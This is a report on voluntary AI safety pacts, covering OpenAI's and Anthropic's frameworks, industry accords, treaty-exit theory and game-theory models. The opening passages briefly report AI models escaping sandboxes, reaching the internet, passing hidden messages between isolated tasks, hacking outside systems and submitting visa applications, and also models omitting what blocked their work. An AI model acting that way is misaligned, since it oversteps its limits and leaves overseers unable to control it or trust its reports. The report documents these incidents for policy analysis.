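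The training pause lasted up to four weeks. On 23 October, OpenAI said it had restarted reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models, after cutting off internet access for frontier training (KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*). It had also used its strongest models to attack the new barriers. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how these models escaped from hardened virtual machines, found new routes to the internet and passed messages between tasks meant to be isolated. The pause gave the company time to find real weaknesses, whatever had prompted it.

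In November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI reports in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that the new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated office work. But in two tests, they more often failed to mention what had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI seems to have made progress on overstepping, one of the two problems that held GPT-6.1 back, but the results on honesty were mixed. Because OpenAI sets its own pass marks, outsiders can't easily tell whether GPT-6.2 met the standard that GPT-6.1 had missed.

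### What OpenAI changed while it rewrote its framework

In August, OpenAI said the next version of its Preparedness Framework would combine its safeguards for training and for release. The breach had shown that even a model not yet classed as Critical could do harm during testing.

Amelia Glaese, a vice president of research, told reporters that OpenAI already had "requirements and expectations for safe development" that varied with the risk, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). Over the following weeks, the company described several of them:

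- It wants stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, instead of relying on checks near the end.
- Astra and similar models have to pass an alignment evaluation before staff can use them internally, as OpenAI explained when it released GPT-6 Astra.
- Developers should have to write structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run.

The last of these would be the biggest change, because the company would have to show that training is safe. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published on the day it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, says such documents should ideally be "safety cases", the detailed arguments about risk that the aviation and nuclear industries use. But OpenAI called this an aspiration, described its guidelines as initial, and said it was still working on a framework to codify them.

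In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described the company's three-stage approach: confining models in sealed environments during research, testing their alignment and watching them closely during internal use, and protecting against misuse and misalignment after release.

These practices are stricter than the 2025 text, but OpenAI has described them without promising to keep them. A safeguard that appears only in a blog post may also fall outside California's law. OpenAI adopted the new rules under unusual scrutiny, and they are more likely to outlast that scrutiny if it writes them into the framework.

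### Anthropic crosses its threshold for AI research

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic said in an amended filing for its stock market listing that it had met its policy's threshold for AI that accelerates AI progress. The threshold applies if the company observes or expects this acceleration. Anthropic said it based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

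Five days earlier, METR had published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, for which Anthropic gave it access to internal data. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. METR's measure is close to Anthropic's own test, but it covers one kind of task and compares the rate of progress with an earlier period rather than with the progress Anthropic would expect without AI's help.

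Crossing the threshold triggered the policy's monitoring and reporting duties, but it required Anthropic to delay only in the two situations that depend on competitors. Unless one of those situations applied, the six-week postponement Anthropic announced that month was voluntary.

The policy that Anthropic replaced in February would have called for a pause unless the company could protect its model weights from state-backed hackers and make a public case that the risk from models with harmful goals was acceptable. The two thresholds differ in detail, but Karnofsky had expected roughly this situation when he argued for dropping the pause commitment.

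METR also reviewed Anthropic's August risk report and found that it had understated the acceleration. The report seems to be the 186-page document behind Anthropic's claim that month that it didn't need to pause. The criticism means that Anthropic's public case for carrying on rested partly on an underestimate of how fast its models were improving, though it doesn't show that the company should have paused.

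Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. That is a serious reason, since faster progress could make the danger worse. But it leaves the public relying on METR, which could see the evidence only because Anthropic let it.

It is also unclear what prompted the declaration. The policy set the threshold, METR had just published its estimate, and a company about to sell shares can get into legal trouble for misleading investors. Any of these could have made Anthropic more forthcoming than it had been in August.

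The episode is an early test of Karnofsky's argument that assessors will be more honest if crossing a threshold doesn't trigger a pause. Anthropic relied on a forecast to declare that it had crossed one, which it would have been much more reluctant to do if the declaration had meant halting development. But METR found that the August report understated how fast Anthropic was moving, even though that report was also written under the new policy, which required no automatic pause.

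## What happens when a company leaves an industry pact or never joins?

A company that breaks its own safety framework answers mainly to itself, whereas in a pact the other companies that made the same promise could object. Among the main collective arrangements, only the EU Code of Practice has a clear legal consequence for a company that leaves, because the law behind the code still applies to that company. In the others, a company can usually stay and do little without losing anything, and one that leaves loses its place at some meetings and gets some bad press.

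### The Frontier Model Forum has rules for joining

A company that wants to join the Forum has to show that it can build or deploy frontier models at scale. The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page also asks for a record of safety work and a willingness to contribute. An applicant has to:

- acknowledge publicly that frontier models pose risks to public safety and society, and publish its guidelines for assessing and reducing them
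- provide evidence that it reviews its models' safety throughout their life, and that a review "may lead to the delay or suspension" of a release
- provide evidence that it supports safety research, including evaluations by third parties
- take part in the Forum's workshops and activities, and help to fund its safety work for at least three years

The second of these is the closest the Forum comes to a pause commitment, but it is much weaker. A company only has to show that a review could delay a model, without saying what result would cause a delay. Anthropic could still meet this condition after dropping its promise to pause, since it remains free to delay a model and did so in November 2026. The criteria also describe what a company must show to join, but don't provide for checking later whether it still qualifies.

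In March 2025, the Forum announced that all its member companies had signed an agreement to share information about weaknesses in their models, threats from people misusing them, and worrying new capabilities. A company that left would presumably stop receiving its rivals' warnings, which may be the best commercial reason to stay. But outsiders can't see what members share, so they can't tell whether a member has stopped contributing.

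The Frontier Model Forum's membership criteria contain no rule on resignation or expulsion. Members' fees fund the Forum, and their representatives sit on the board that oversees it, according to its *Our mission* page. A company's competitors would therefore probably decide whether to expel it, and several of them have weakened their own policies. Expelling a member would also cost the Forum a fee. The easiest way for a member to leave is to wait until its three-year minimum term ends and then stop paying. If that term applied to the four founders, theirs ended in July 2026.

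In 2025, the Forum's six members were its founders plus Amazon and Meta, which had joined the year before. xAI, Nvidia, Mistral and the Chinese developers were not members. A company's absence is hard to interpret, because the company may have declined, never applied or not qualified.

### Two members left the Partnership on AI in 2020

Formal exits are so rare that the best-known examples come from the Partnership on AI, an older body with broader aims. Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft founded it in 2016 to work out good practice with universities and campaign groups. Members join working groups and endorse some general principles, and member companies pay fees.

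Baidu, the Chinese search company, joined the Partnership on AI in 2018 but let its membership lapse less than two years later, Wired reported in June 2020. The reported reason was the cost, although relations between the United States and China were also deteriorating. Baidu made no public protest and said it was still discussing whether to renew.

Access Now, a digital rights group, resigned that October. In a public letter, it said that civil society's role in the Partnership was shrinking, and that it had not found that membership changed companies' attitudes or led them to consult groups like itself systematically. Access Now was also increasingly calling for outright bans on some technologies, such as facial recognition for mass surveillance, which left less room for compromise with companies.

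Baidu's exit showed almost nothing about whether the Partnership worked, but Access Now's letter gave a member's first-hand account. Access Now had its own agenda, but it had also sat in the meetings. It could be frank because it had no AI products to sell and its supporters might well admire it for leaving. A company would have had to explain to customers and officials why it no longer wanted to belong to a group that promotes responsible AI.

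### Refusing the EU Code doesn't remove the duty

The European Commission published its Code of Practice in July 2025, a few weeks before the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply. Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and, for the most capable models, safety and security. A company joins by signing the code and must then do what it requires, such as keeping a safety framework and reporting serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office.

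Meta refused to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, wrote that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI" and argued that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the AI Act. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. It objected that the rest was harmful to innovation and called the copyright rules overreach. Google signed the whole code but complained publicly that parts of it could slow down AI in Europe. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral also signed.

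The Act requires companies that don't sign to demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission assesses. Meta has to do this for everything the code covers, and xAI for transparency and copyright. The Commission suggested that such companies compare their measures with those in the code and explain the gaps. It also warned that they might get more requests for information and for access to their models, because the AI Office would know less about how they were complying.

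Signatories get a simpler way to show that they comply, and the Commission can take their commitments into account when it sets a fine. A company that refuses to sign loses these advantages but can choose its own methods and contest the regulator's reading of the law without having first endorsed it. This could be a reasonable choice for a company with many lawyers.

The Act has no rules on how a signatory withdraws. But companies can choose whether to rely on a code, so a signatory could presumably leave. It would then be in Meta's position, with the same legal duties as before, and it would have drawn the regulator's attention. Quietly ignoring the code would also be risky, because the Commission has been able to investigate and fine companies since August 2026.

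### The 2023 commitments lost the government they were made to

On 20 January 2025, President Trump revoked the executive order on AI that President Biden had signed in October 2023. AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* entry lists that order as defunct. The revocation didn't release companies from their White House commitments, though people sometimes assume it did. The first companies made those commitments three months before the order was signed, and the commitments end only when there is similar regulation.

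However, most of the government's side of the arrangement is gone. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2024), published in July, when Apple became the sixteenth company to sign, is now on an archive site for the Biden administration. The revoked order had also required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government, the closest thing to a legal duty behind the pledges.

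In June 2026, Trump signed an order that set up a voluntary review of new models before release. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* reports that a May draft would have given the government 90 days to examine a model. The signed order allows 30 days, after objections from the industry and David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had advised the White House on AI. The new review overlaps with the old pledges on testing and sharing information, but it is a separate arrangement between companies and the government and didn't revive those pledges.

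The status of the commitments became uncertain. In March 2025, the Midas Project noticed that Anthropic had removed its list of them from its website. After TechCrunch reported this, Anthropic said it remained committed to them and would add a section showing how its work matched them. The removal may only have been a website cleanup, but if nobody had noticed it, the public would have had no way to know whether Anthropic still considered itself bound.

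### What the September 2026 accord requires

The newest pact is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the term Trump now prefers to "artificial intelligence". Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is part of SpaceX. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

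1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, both in training and in use. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should keep models from hacking into systems or accessing them in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls too.
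4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The fourth layer could be the most valuable. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. An internal team can't do much if executives are free to ignore its warnings. A board committee could overrule those executives, provided its members are independent and receive the warnings.

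Unlike the Seoul commitments, the accord doesn't include a level of risk at which a company must stop. Its four layers are about whether a company's controls work, so a company could have excellent auditors and still decide to release a very dangerous model.

Stan (2026) reported in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* that the one-page text sets no penalties and originally had no timeline. It also has no withdrawal procedure. Trump called it "morally binding" and, according to Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, compared it to a constitution. Unlike most constitutions, the accord has no courts to interpret it and no rules for amending it. A signatory could leave by announcing its withdrawal, or could decide that what it already does is enough.

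Before the text came out, *Trump, Johnson preview a new AI self-policing pact* (Gold and Talcott, 2026) reported that House Speaker Mike Johnson had hinted at firmer enforcement, speaking of "consequences" for companies that fall short. The signatories also accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. However, Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* notes that Trump continues to oppose federal legislation and that Congress is at an impasse. Trump also told reporters that it was "very hard" for an outsider to get into such complex models, even though the pact depends on external auditors.

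The accord's origins help explain its gentle terms, since companies that write their own obligations are unlikely to choose ones they expect to struggle with. Stan recounts reports by Semafor and Politico that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had the idea while talking to Johnson at a state dinner for China's president. Zuckerberg circulated a draft before the White House lunch, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia gathered support for it. Some of Politico's sources said that Huang and administration officials also helped shape the text.

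The signatories disagree about how much more they should do. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who had been calling for the industry to slow down, said the accord was only "a start", and Zuckerberg said much the same. Sacks described it as companies "accepting responsibility" for safety. Alex Pascal, who runs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks.

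Microsoft and Amazon are the most conspicuous absentees from the accord. Satya Nadella and Jeff Bezos attended the lunch where the other companies agreed to it, but neither company signed. Both companies belong to the Frontier Model Forum and signed the 2023 commitments, so they don't avoid voluntary pacts in general. xAI did join the accord, although it hadn't signed the 2023 commitments and had signed only one of the three chapters of the EU Code.

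### What has happened since the accord

Unlike the 2023 commitments, the accord now has a body whose job is to follow it up. Trump announced this task force, the Super Intelligence Force, in early October. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports that an incident at Anthropic prompted its first "action". A State Department spokesman said that a model Anthropic was testing had submitted visa applications. The task force adopted its charter a few days later (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*).

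On 3 December, the task force met the six signatories and they agreed on the first deadlines, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out:

| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models |
| End of December 2026 | Engage an auditor from outside the company |
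| End of December 2026 | Publish a plan, with dates, for introducing technical controls |
| End of January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards for these controls |
| End of January 2027 | Try to have a committee of independent directors meet and check whether it is keeping the accord |

These dates make the accord easier to check. On 1 January, journalists can ask all six companies whether they have hired an auditor and produced a roadmap. A company that hasn't will have broken a specific promise, which is much harder to justify than a weak interpretation of "alignment".

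But the deadlines mostly cover setup. As Stan points out, the pledges remain voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish their work. The companies already have safety staff, so forming a team may mean little more than giving some of them a new title. According to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, the White House said companies "will aim to" have the board committee meet, so a company could miss that deadline and still say it had tried. A committee that meets in January may be reviewing the work of an auditor who started a month earlier.

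The auditors will report to the company's own board committee, so the public may never learn what they find. Publishing even a short summary, with the auditor's name and what the company let the auditor see, would strengthen the promise considerably.

### Silence is usually cheaper than leaving

No company has publicly resigned from the 2023 commitments, although some have done little to carry them out. This is probably because a company loses more by announcing that it is leaving than by staying on the list and doing less.

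| Pact | If it announces that it is leaving | If it stays and does less |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | It probably loses rivals' warnings and its say on the board | It keeps paying fees, and other members may complain in private |
| Partnership on AI | It loses its place in the working groups, but saves the fee | It keeps paying the fee |
| EU Code of Practice | It has to show compliance another way, and can expect more questions | It risks action by the regulator |
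| 2023 White House commitments | It gets bad headlines | Usually nothing |
| 2026 accord | It gets bad headlines and may anger the White House | It may miss public deadlines, without a formal penalty |

Suppose that resigning from a pact brings a company a week of bad publicity. If it stays and quietly breaks its promise, outsiders have a one in five chance of finding out, and the publicity is then twice as bad because the company also looks dishonest. On average, staying does less than half as much damage as resigning. These numbers are invented, but resigning only becomes the less damaging choice if outsiders are likely to discover the breach or if discovery does far more harm.

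A signatory's resignation from the accord could also hurt the companies that remain, because it would give supporters of regulation a good example of why voluntary promises aren't enough. The others would therefore probably rather keep a member that does little than have it resign publicly, which makes them poor enforcers of their own pact.

The two exits from the Partnership on AI fit this pattern. Baidu paid a membership fee, and Access Now gave up staff time and some credibility, because its name helped make the Partnership look like more than an industry club. Both had something to gain by leaving, whereas a company gives up nothing by simply keeping its name on the White House's list.

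### What outsiders can learn from a refusal

A public refusal gives outsiders a date and a reason they can test, although it is also easy to criticise. xAI, for example, signed the safety chapter but rejected the other two, which showed that it wasn't objecting to safety rules as such.

Meta's record is harder to interpret. It refused a detailed code that a regulator enforces, but a year later its chief executive drafted a one-page accord with no enforcement. Meta may accept safety promises only when it can judge for itself whether it has kept them. The reason could also be legal uncertainty, as Meta says, since one page of general principles creates less of it than three chapters of detailed measures. The amount of access Meta gives its external auditor under the accord would help show which explanation is right.

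Companies may exaggerate their objections to a pact to get better terms, and a company that refuses to sign may behave no worse than those that sign. A refusal is evidence of what a company is unwilling to promise, which is only loosely related to how safe its models are.

Quietly breaking a pact is worse for outsiders than openly leaving it, because it also makes the other companies' signatures less informative. Suppose ten companies sign a pact and six keep it. If the other four resigned, the list would include only companies that comply. If they stay, a listed company has only a 60% chance of complying, and somebody has to investigate each one to find out whether it does.

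One simple remedy is for a government or watchdog to ask every signatory each year whether it still considers itself bound and what it has done to keep each promise. A company could answer evasively or lie, but it could no longer let a commitment lapse without saying anything. A single news story was enough to get Anthropic to confirm that it still stood by the 2023 commitments.

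## In theory, does the freedom to leave strengthen a pact or hollow it out?

AI companies that sign a safety pact, like countries that sign a treaty, join voluntarily, and usually nobody can make them stay. Scholars who study treaties have found that a way out can attract members and allow bolder promises, but it works best if members lose something by using it. If they can leave without losing anything, a pact tends either to require little or to stay small.

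### Why a way out can attract members

Joining a pact is risky when nobody knows how burdensome it will become. Helfer (2005), in *Exiting Treaties*, argues that a right to withdraw reduces this risk, so more countries join and may agree to deeper commitments. But once the treaty is in force, countries may use the same right to leave, or threaten to, whenever compliance becomes inconvenient. Members that would prefer to cooperate may also put less effort into it, because their partners could soon leave.

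In practice, countries seldom leave treaties. Between 1945 and 2004, they ratified multilateral treaties 32,021 times and left them 1,547 times, or about once for every 21 ratifications. So a right to leave doesn't usually empty a treaty of its members, although some countries may have stayed and ignored their promises.

An escape clause lets a member suspend a promise for a while without leaving the pact. *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (Rosendorff and Milner, 2001) models two governments that agree to keep trade barriers low but can't predict how hard their own industries will lobby for protection. In each period, a government can keep its promise, accept a penalty to use the escape clause, or break the agreement and lose the other side's cooperation for good.

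The size of the penalty matters a lot. Suppose a company in a similar pact would gain 1 by skipping a safeguard in an ordinary year, and 10 in a year when a rival is about to overtake it. If it lost the pact for good, it would be 6 worse off.

- If the penalty is 0.5, the company uses the escape clause every year, and the promise means almost nothing.
- If it is 3, the company keeps its promise in ordinary years. In a bad year it escapes, which leaves it with 7, because breaking the pact would leave it with only 4.
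- If it is 8, escaping in a bad year would leave it with 2, so it breaks the pact instead.

A moderate penalty makes the pact last longer than a very high one. A company that owes the penalty also has a reason to pay it without being forced, since paying preserves its reputation and its place in the pact. The other members only need to be able to see that it has paid.

Rosendorff and Milner add that escape clauses make agreements easier to reach, because negotiators fight less hard over terms they won't be stuck with forever. They credit the political scientist Barbara Koremenos with a similar argument for agreements that expire or that members regularly renegotiate, though they expect renegotiating a whole agreement to be more burdensome than using an escape clause.

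Their evidence from trade also suggests that governments prefer the easiest way out. Governments that used the main escape clause in the world trade rules had to compensate exporters or face retaliation, and they used it only 150 times between 1950 and 1994. They used the anti-dumping rules, which were easier to invoke, more than 2,000 times from 1970 onwards. An AI company with several ways out will probably choose the easiest too, so a well-designed escape clause won't do much if the company can reinterpret its promise without penalty.

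Outsiders may also be unable to tell whether a company really needs to escape a commitment. Bagwell and Staiger (2004), in *Enforcement, Private Political Pressure and the GATT/WTO Escape Clause*, studied this problem in trade, where each government knows how much political pressure it faces but the others don't. A penalty for using the escape clause helps, because a government that is exaggerating its difficulties has less reason to accept the penalty.

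### Threatening to leave

Members can also use the right to leave to change a pact from inside. The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that unhappy members of an organisation can leave or complain, and that a believable threat to leave makes others take their complaints more seriously. Helfer applies this to the United States, which left the International Labour Organization and UNESCO in the 1970s and 1980s, taking its funding with it, and rejoined both after pressing them to change.

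Threatening to leave works best for members the others can't do without. A leading AI developer could threaten to leave a pact unless its rivals accepted outside audits, but it could just as easily use the same threat to demand weaker rules. Helfer makes a similar point about climate treaties, in which countries with low-lying coasts might make large concessions to keep a big manufacturing country from leaving.

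The freedom to leave might also improve a pact by removing its worst members. Helfer describes an experiment in which players could cooperate, cheat or take a fixed payment to leave the game. Cheaters were more likely to leave than cooperators, although the researchers had expected cooperators to leave because cheaters were exploiting them. AI companies have less reason to leave a safety pact, since they would mostly get bad press for it instead of being paid as the players were.

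### A promise everyone keeps may ask for little

In the early 1990s, several scholars argued that countries keep most of their treaties without any threat of punishment, and that breaches usually come from vague wording or a lack of means to comply. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, replied that countries tend to sign treaties they will find easy to keep. They compare this to a school orchestra that has lost most of its rehearsals to budget cuts, but may make no more mistakes than before because it has switched to easier music.

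Downs and his co-authors measure the depth of a treaty by how far countries have to depart from what they would have done without it. A deeper treaty gives members more to gain by cheating, so it needs a stronger threat of punishment. They illustrate this with two countries that would otherwise charge tariffs of 100%. Two periods of retaliation are enough to enforce a 5% cut, but even endless retaliation can't enforce a cut of more than about 37%.

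By this measure, the White House pledge to report what models can do was shallow, because companies already publish that information to sell their models. A commitment to pause is deep. A company that has kept all its promises may have avoided making deep ones.

This argument is hard to test because nobody can observe what a country or company would have done without the agreement. Downs and colleagues suggest estimating this from its situation when it signed or from the trend beforehand, but admit that both methods are crude. They show that there is very little evidence of deep promises succeeding without enforcement, but not that such promises always fail.

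### Why a pact can stop at three members out of six

If no outside authority can enforce a pact, it has to be self-enforcing, meaning each member prefers to keep it because of how the others would respond if that member left. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) uses two models to argue that such agreements achieve little when many countries share a resource. *A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett, 1998) has a simpler model that is easy to adapt to AI companies.

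Suppose there are six firms. Each firm's safeguards cost it 5 and give every firm, including itself, a benefit of 2, perhaps because an accident at one firm would damage trust in all of them. No firm would adopt safeguards alone, since it would pay 5 to get 2.

If two firms adopt safeguards together, each gets 2 × 2 − 5 = −1, which is worse than getting nothing. Three is the smallest group worth joining, because each member then gets 3 × 2 − 5 = 1. A group of three is also stable, because if one firm left, the other two would drop their safeguards too, and the firm that left would get 0 instead of 1.

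A fourth firm would get 4 × 2 − 5 = 3 by joining. But it gets 6 from the three members' safeguards without paying for any of its own, so it stays out and the pact stops at three. The members get 1 each and the outsiders get 6 each, for a total of 21. If all six joined, each would get 7, for a total of 42.

Barrett's most discouraging result is that pacts like this attract the most members when there is the least to gain. The table shows what happens to the six firms if only the cost of safeguards changes.

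| Cost of each firm's safeguards | Firms that join | Total value of the pact | Total value if all six joined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 18 | 54 |
| 5 | 3 | 21 | 42 |
| 7 | 4 | 20 | 30 |
| 9 | 5 | 15 | 18 |
| 11 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

When safeguards cost 11, the pact is barely worthwhile. No firm leaves, because the other five would then lose money and stop. At a cost of 3, the pact is so valuable that two firms would keep it going alone, and the other four leave because they know this.

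The problem also arises when firms can choose how much to do, rather than all or nothing. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization published an example based on Barrett's work in which ten countries each decide how much pollution to cut. Three of them form a pact, which raises the total benefit from 38,000 to 57,200. Full cooperation would have raised it to 200,000.

### How to keep all six in

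Suppose that safeguards cost 5 again and all six firms have somehow joined. Each gets 7. A firm that leaves while the other five stay gets 10, so it gains 3. An exit cost is anything a member loses by leaving, such as a deposit, customers or access to rivals' warnings. An exit cost of 3 cancels the gain, and a higher one leaves every firm better off staying.

An exit cost doesn't have to scare companies away from joining a pact. Suppose one firm thinks there is a one in four chance that its own safeguards will cost 40 instead of 5. If it could never leave, it would expect to be 1.75 worse off than with no pact, so it would oppose one. With an exit cost of 3, it would stay if its safeguards cost 5, and gain 7. If they cost 40, it would leave, pay 3, and still gain 7 as long as the others stayed in.

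A minimum participation clause can also hold the six together. Under it, a firm's promise binds only while enough others are also bound. If the minimum is six, any firm that leaves ends the pact and gets 0 instead of 7, so no firm wants to leave.

But the other five would rather continue, because they would get 5 each by keeping their safeguards and nothing by dropping them. A firm that expects them to continue will leave anyway and collect its 10. The rule therefore works only if the pact ends automatically and the five can't sign a new one the next day.

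Negotiators can always meet again, so in Barrett's theory a threat counts only if the members who have to carry it out would still want to when the time comes. That limits a self-enforcing pact among these six firms to three members. Barrett also notes that most treaties end up with more members than their minimum. The minimum-membership clause may therefore be more useful for reassuring countries that they won't be acting alone than for stopping them from leaving.

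### What happens in an AI race without a pact?

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first very powerful AI. The model doesn't include pacts, so its results show the kind of race companies might return to if a pact collapsed.

Each team has a random level of skill and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its skill minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner has chosen a safety level of 0.7, it has a 70% chance of success and a 30% chance of causing a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's success is worth less to a losing team the more hostile the teams are, and at full enmity it is worth 0, the same as a disaster.

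Each team then cuts its safety until the added danger of a further cut would outweigh the better chance of winning. The table uses the paper's formulas to show the chance of disaster in a race where skill and safety both range from 0 to 1.

| Race | No team knows any team's skill, even its own | Each team knows only its own skill | Every team knows every team's skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, full enmity | 50% | 67% | 67% |
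| Five teams, full enmity | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, half enmity | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, half enmity | 60% | 72% | 67% |

In these cases, the danger rises with the number of teams and with their enmity, meaning how much they mind losing. Surprisingly, it is lowest when no team knows its own skill or any other's. When the teams know one another's skill, the leader needs a margin just large enough to stop the runner-up from racing, so its level of safety depends on the size of its lead. At full enmity, a lead of 0.2 means a safety level of 0.2 and an 80% chance of disaster.

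This is a problem for pacts because members need to check whether the others are keeping their promises. Ideally, they would share evidence about their safeguards without revealing how close they are to the lead. But a report on a model's dangerous abilities is likely to reveal both.

The model is very simple. Teams choose their safety level only once, and there are no regulators or customers. Its percentages therefore aren't forecasts, but the model is useful for showing which changes would make a race safer, such as merging teams or reducing hostility between them.

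### A model in which companies choose whether to promise

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models promises directly. Two developers race over many rounds towards a large prize. Taking safety precautions lowers a developer's payoff in every round and slows it down. A developer that skips them moves faster, but if it wins, a disaster may wipe out everything it has gained.

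What the developers do depends on the risk of disaster. If unsafe developers are 1.5 times as fast, as in the main example, there are three possibilities:

- Above a risk of about 78%, developers choose safety without any pact.
- Between about 33% and 78%, they would be better off if they were all safe, but they drift towards racing.
- Below about 33%, they are better off as a group if they all race. They reach the prize 1.5 times as fast and keep it more than two-thirds of the time.

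Punishing all unsafe developers would help in the middle range, but in the lowest range it would discourage risks that Han and colleagues consider worthwhile. They therefore let developers choose, before the race, whether to promise safety. The promise takes effect only if both agree. If only one is willing, it usually races too. If a developer breaks its promise, either its rival or an outside institution slows it down, though a rival that does this may also slow itself down. A developer that openly refuses to promise faces no penalty.

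Han and colleagues simulated a population of 100 developers that tended to copy whichever strategy was doing well. Some openly refused to promise, some promised and cheated, and some kept their promise but left the punishing to others. In the middle range, voluntary promises with penalties produced more safety than penalties alone. In the lowest range, the same arrangement left developers free to take risks.

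This is good evidence for letting companies decide whether to join, but it doesn't support letting them leave without penalty. The penalty for breaking a promise is central to the design, and the White House and Seoul commitments include no such penalty.

The model also treats a disaster as a loss for the unsafe developer alone. Racing with a 30% chance of disaster therefore counts as good for society. That assumption might be reasonable if the disaster is a failed product, but not if it is a pandemic.

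### Where the assumptions fail

Barrett's firms are identical, while AI companies differ in their leads, their money and what they could gain by racing. Suppose one of the six firms is about to take the lead, and delays raise the cost of its safeguards from 5 to 8. It would gain 6 by leaving, so an exit cost of 3 would keep the other five in the pact but not this firm, which may have the most dangerous model. Companies would also disagree about how high the exit cost should be. Rosendorff and Milner study only identical countries, but they expect that the countries best able to withstand pressure would want a higher penalty than the rest.

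Barrett also assumes that everyone can see what everyone else does. If a firm can secretly drop its safeguards while staying in the pact of six, it gets 10 and avoids the penalty for leaving. That penalty could therefore encourage cheating. If the others have a one in four chance of catching the firm, the penalty for cheating has to be at least 12 to cancel the gain of 3. Better monitoring would allow a smaller penalty, which companies would probably be more willing to accept.

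Retaliation also needs time to work. Suppose a firm gains 3 this year by leaving the pact of six, and would lose 7 next year because the pact would collapse. It will stay only if it thinks there is at least a 43% chance that next year will still matter. Trade negotiators can usually count on dealing with each other again, but a company that expects to win the AI race within months may not care whether its rivals cooperate with it afterwards.

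Finally, some harm is permanent. A government that has used an escape clause can lower its tariffs again and compensate exporters, but an AI company can't take back stolen model weights. Much of the harm would also fall on people outside the pact, and the firms have no reason to count it. If each firm's safeguards were worth 20 to the public, a pact that stopped at three of the six firms would leave the public 60 worse off, which is more than the 42 that full cooperation is worth to the firms.

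### When each case holds

The freedom to leave is most likely to strengthen a pact when companies are unsure how burdensome their promises will be and a stricter pact would keep important companies out. Others have to be able to see when a company uses its exit. Using it has to hurt the company more than it would help in an ordinary year, but less than the collapse of the whole pact would. The companies also need to expect to deal with each other for years, and any harm done while one is out has to be repairable.

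A pact is more likely to be hollow if a company can drop its safeguards without anyone noticing, or if keeping the promise becomes a serious disadvantage just when a rival is close and the race is nearly over. In either case, every company may still join a pact that is easy to leave, but mostly because they don't expect to keep the promise when it matters.

How hard it should be to leave therefore depends on the promise. If a company delays a routine safety report, a public explanation and a modest penalty may be enough, because it can publish the report later. A promise not to release a model that could help someone start a pandemic should be much harder to leave, since one exception could do permanent damage. Most companies put both kinds of promise in the same document and can amend them by the same procedure.

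## What happened in other industries whose members could leave?

Chemical companies, banks and nuclear operators have all formed voluntary pacts, some much harder to leave than others. Chemical companies could leave easily, but most stayed, probably because membership helped their image and demanded little. American banks came under political pressure to leave their pact, which closed less than a year after the first big departures. Nuclear operators could hardly leave. Their pact has the best reputation of the three, but its effect is the hardest to measure.

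### Responsible Care attracted dirtier companies

In 1984, an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. The main US trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a programme that all its members had to adopt.

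The programme's six codes contained more than 100 management practices but no targets for how much pollution a company had to cut. Each company assessed its own progress once a year. One of the association's board members called this approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but it never did.

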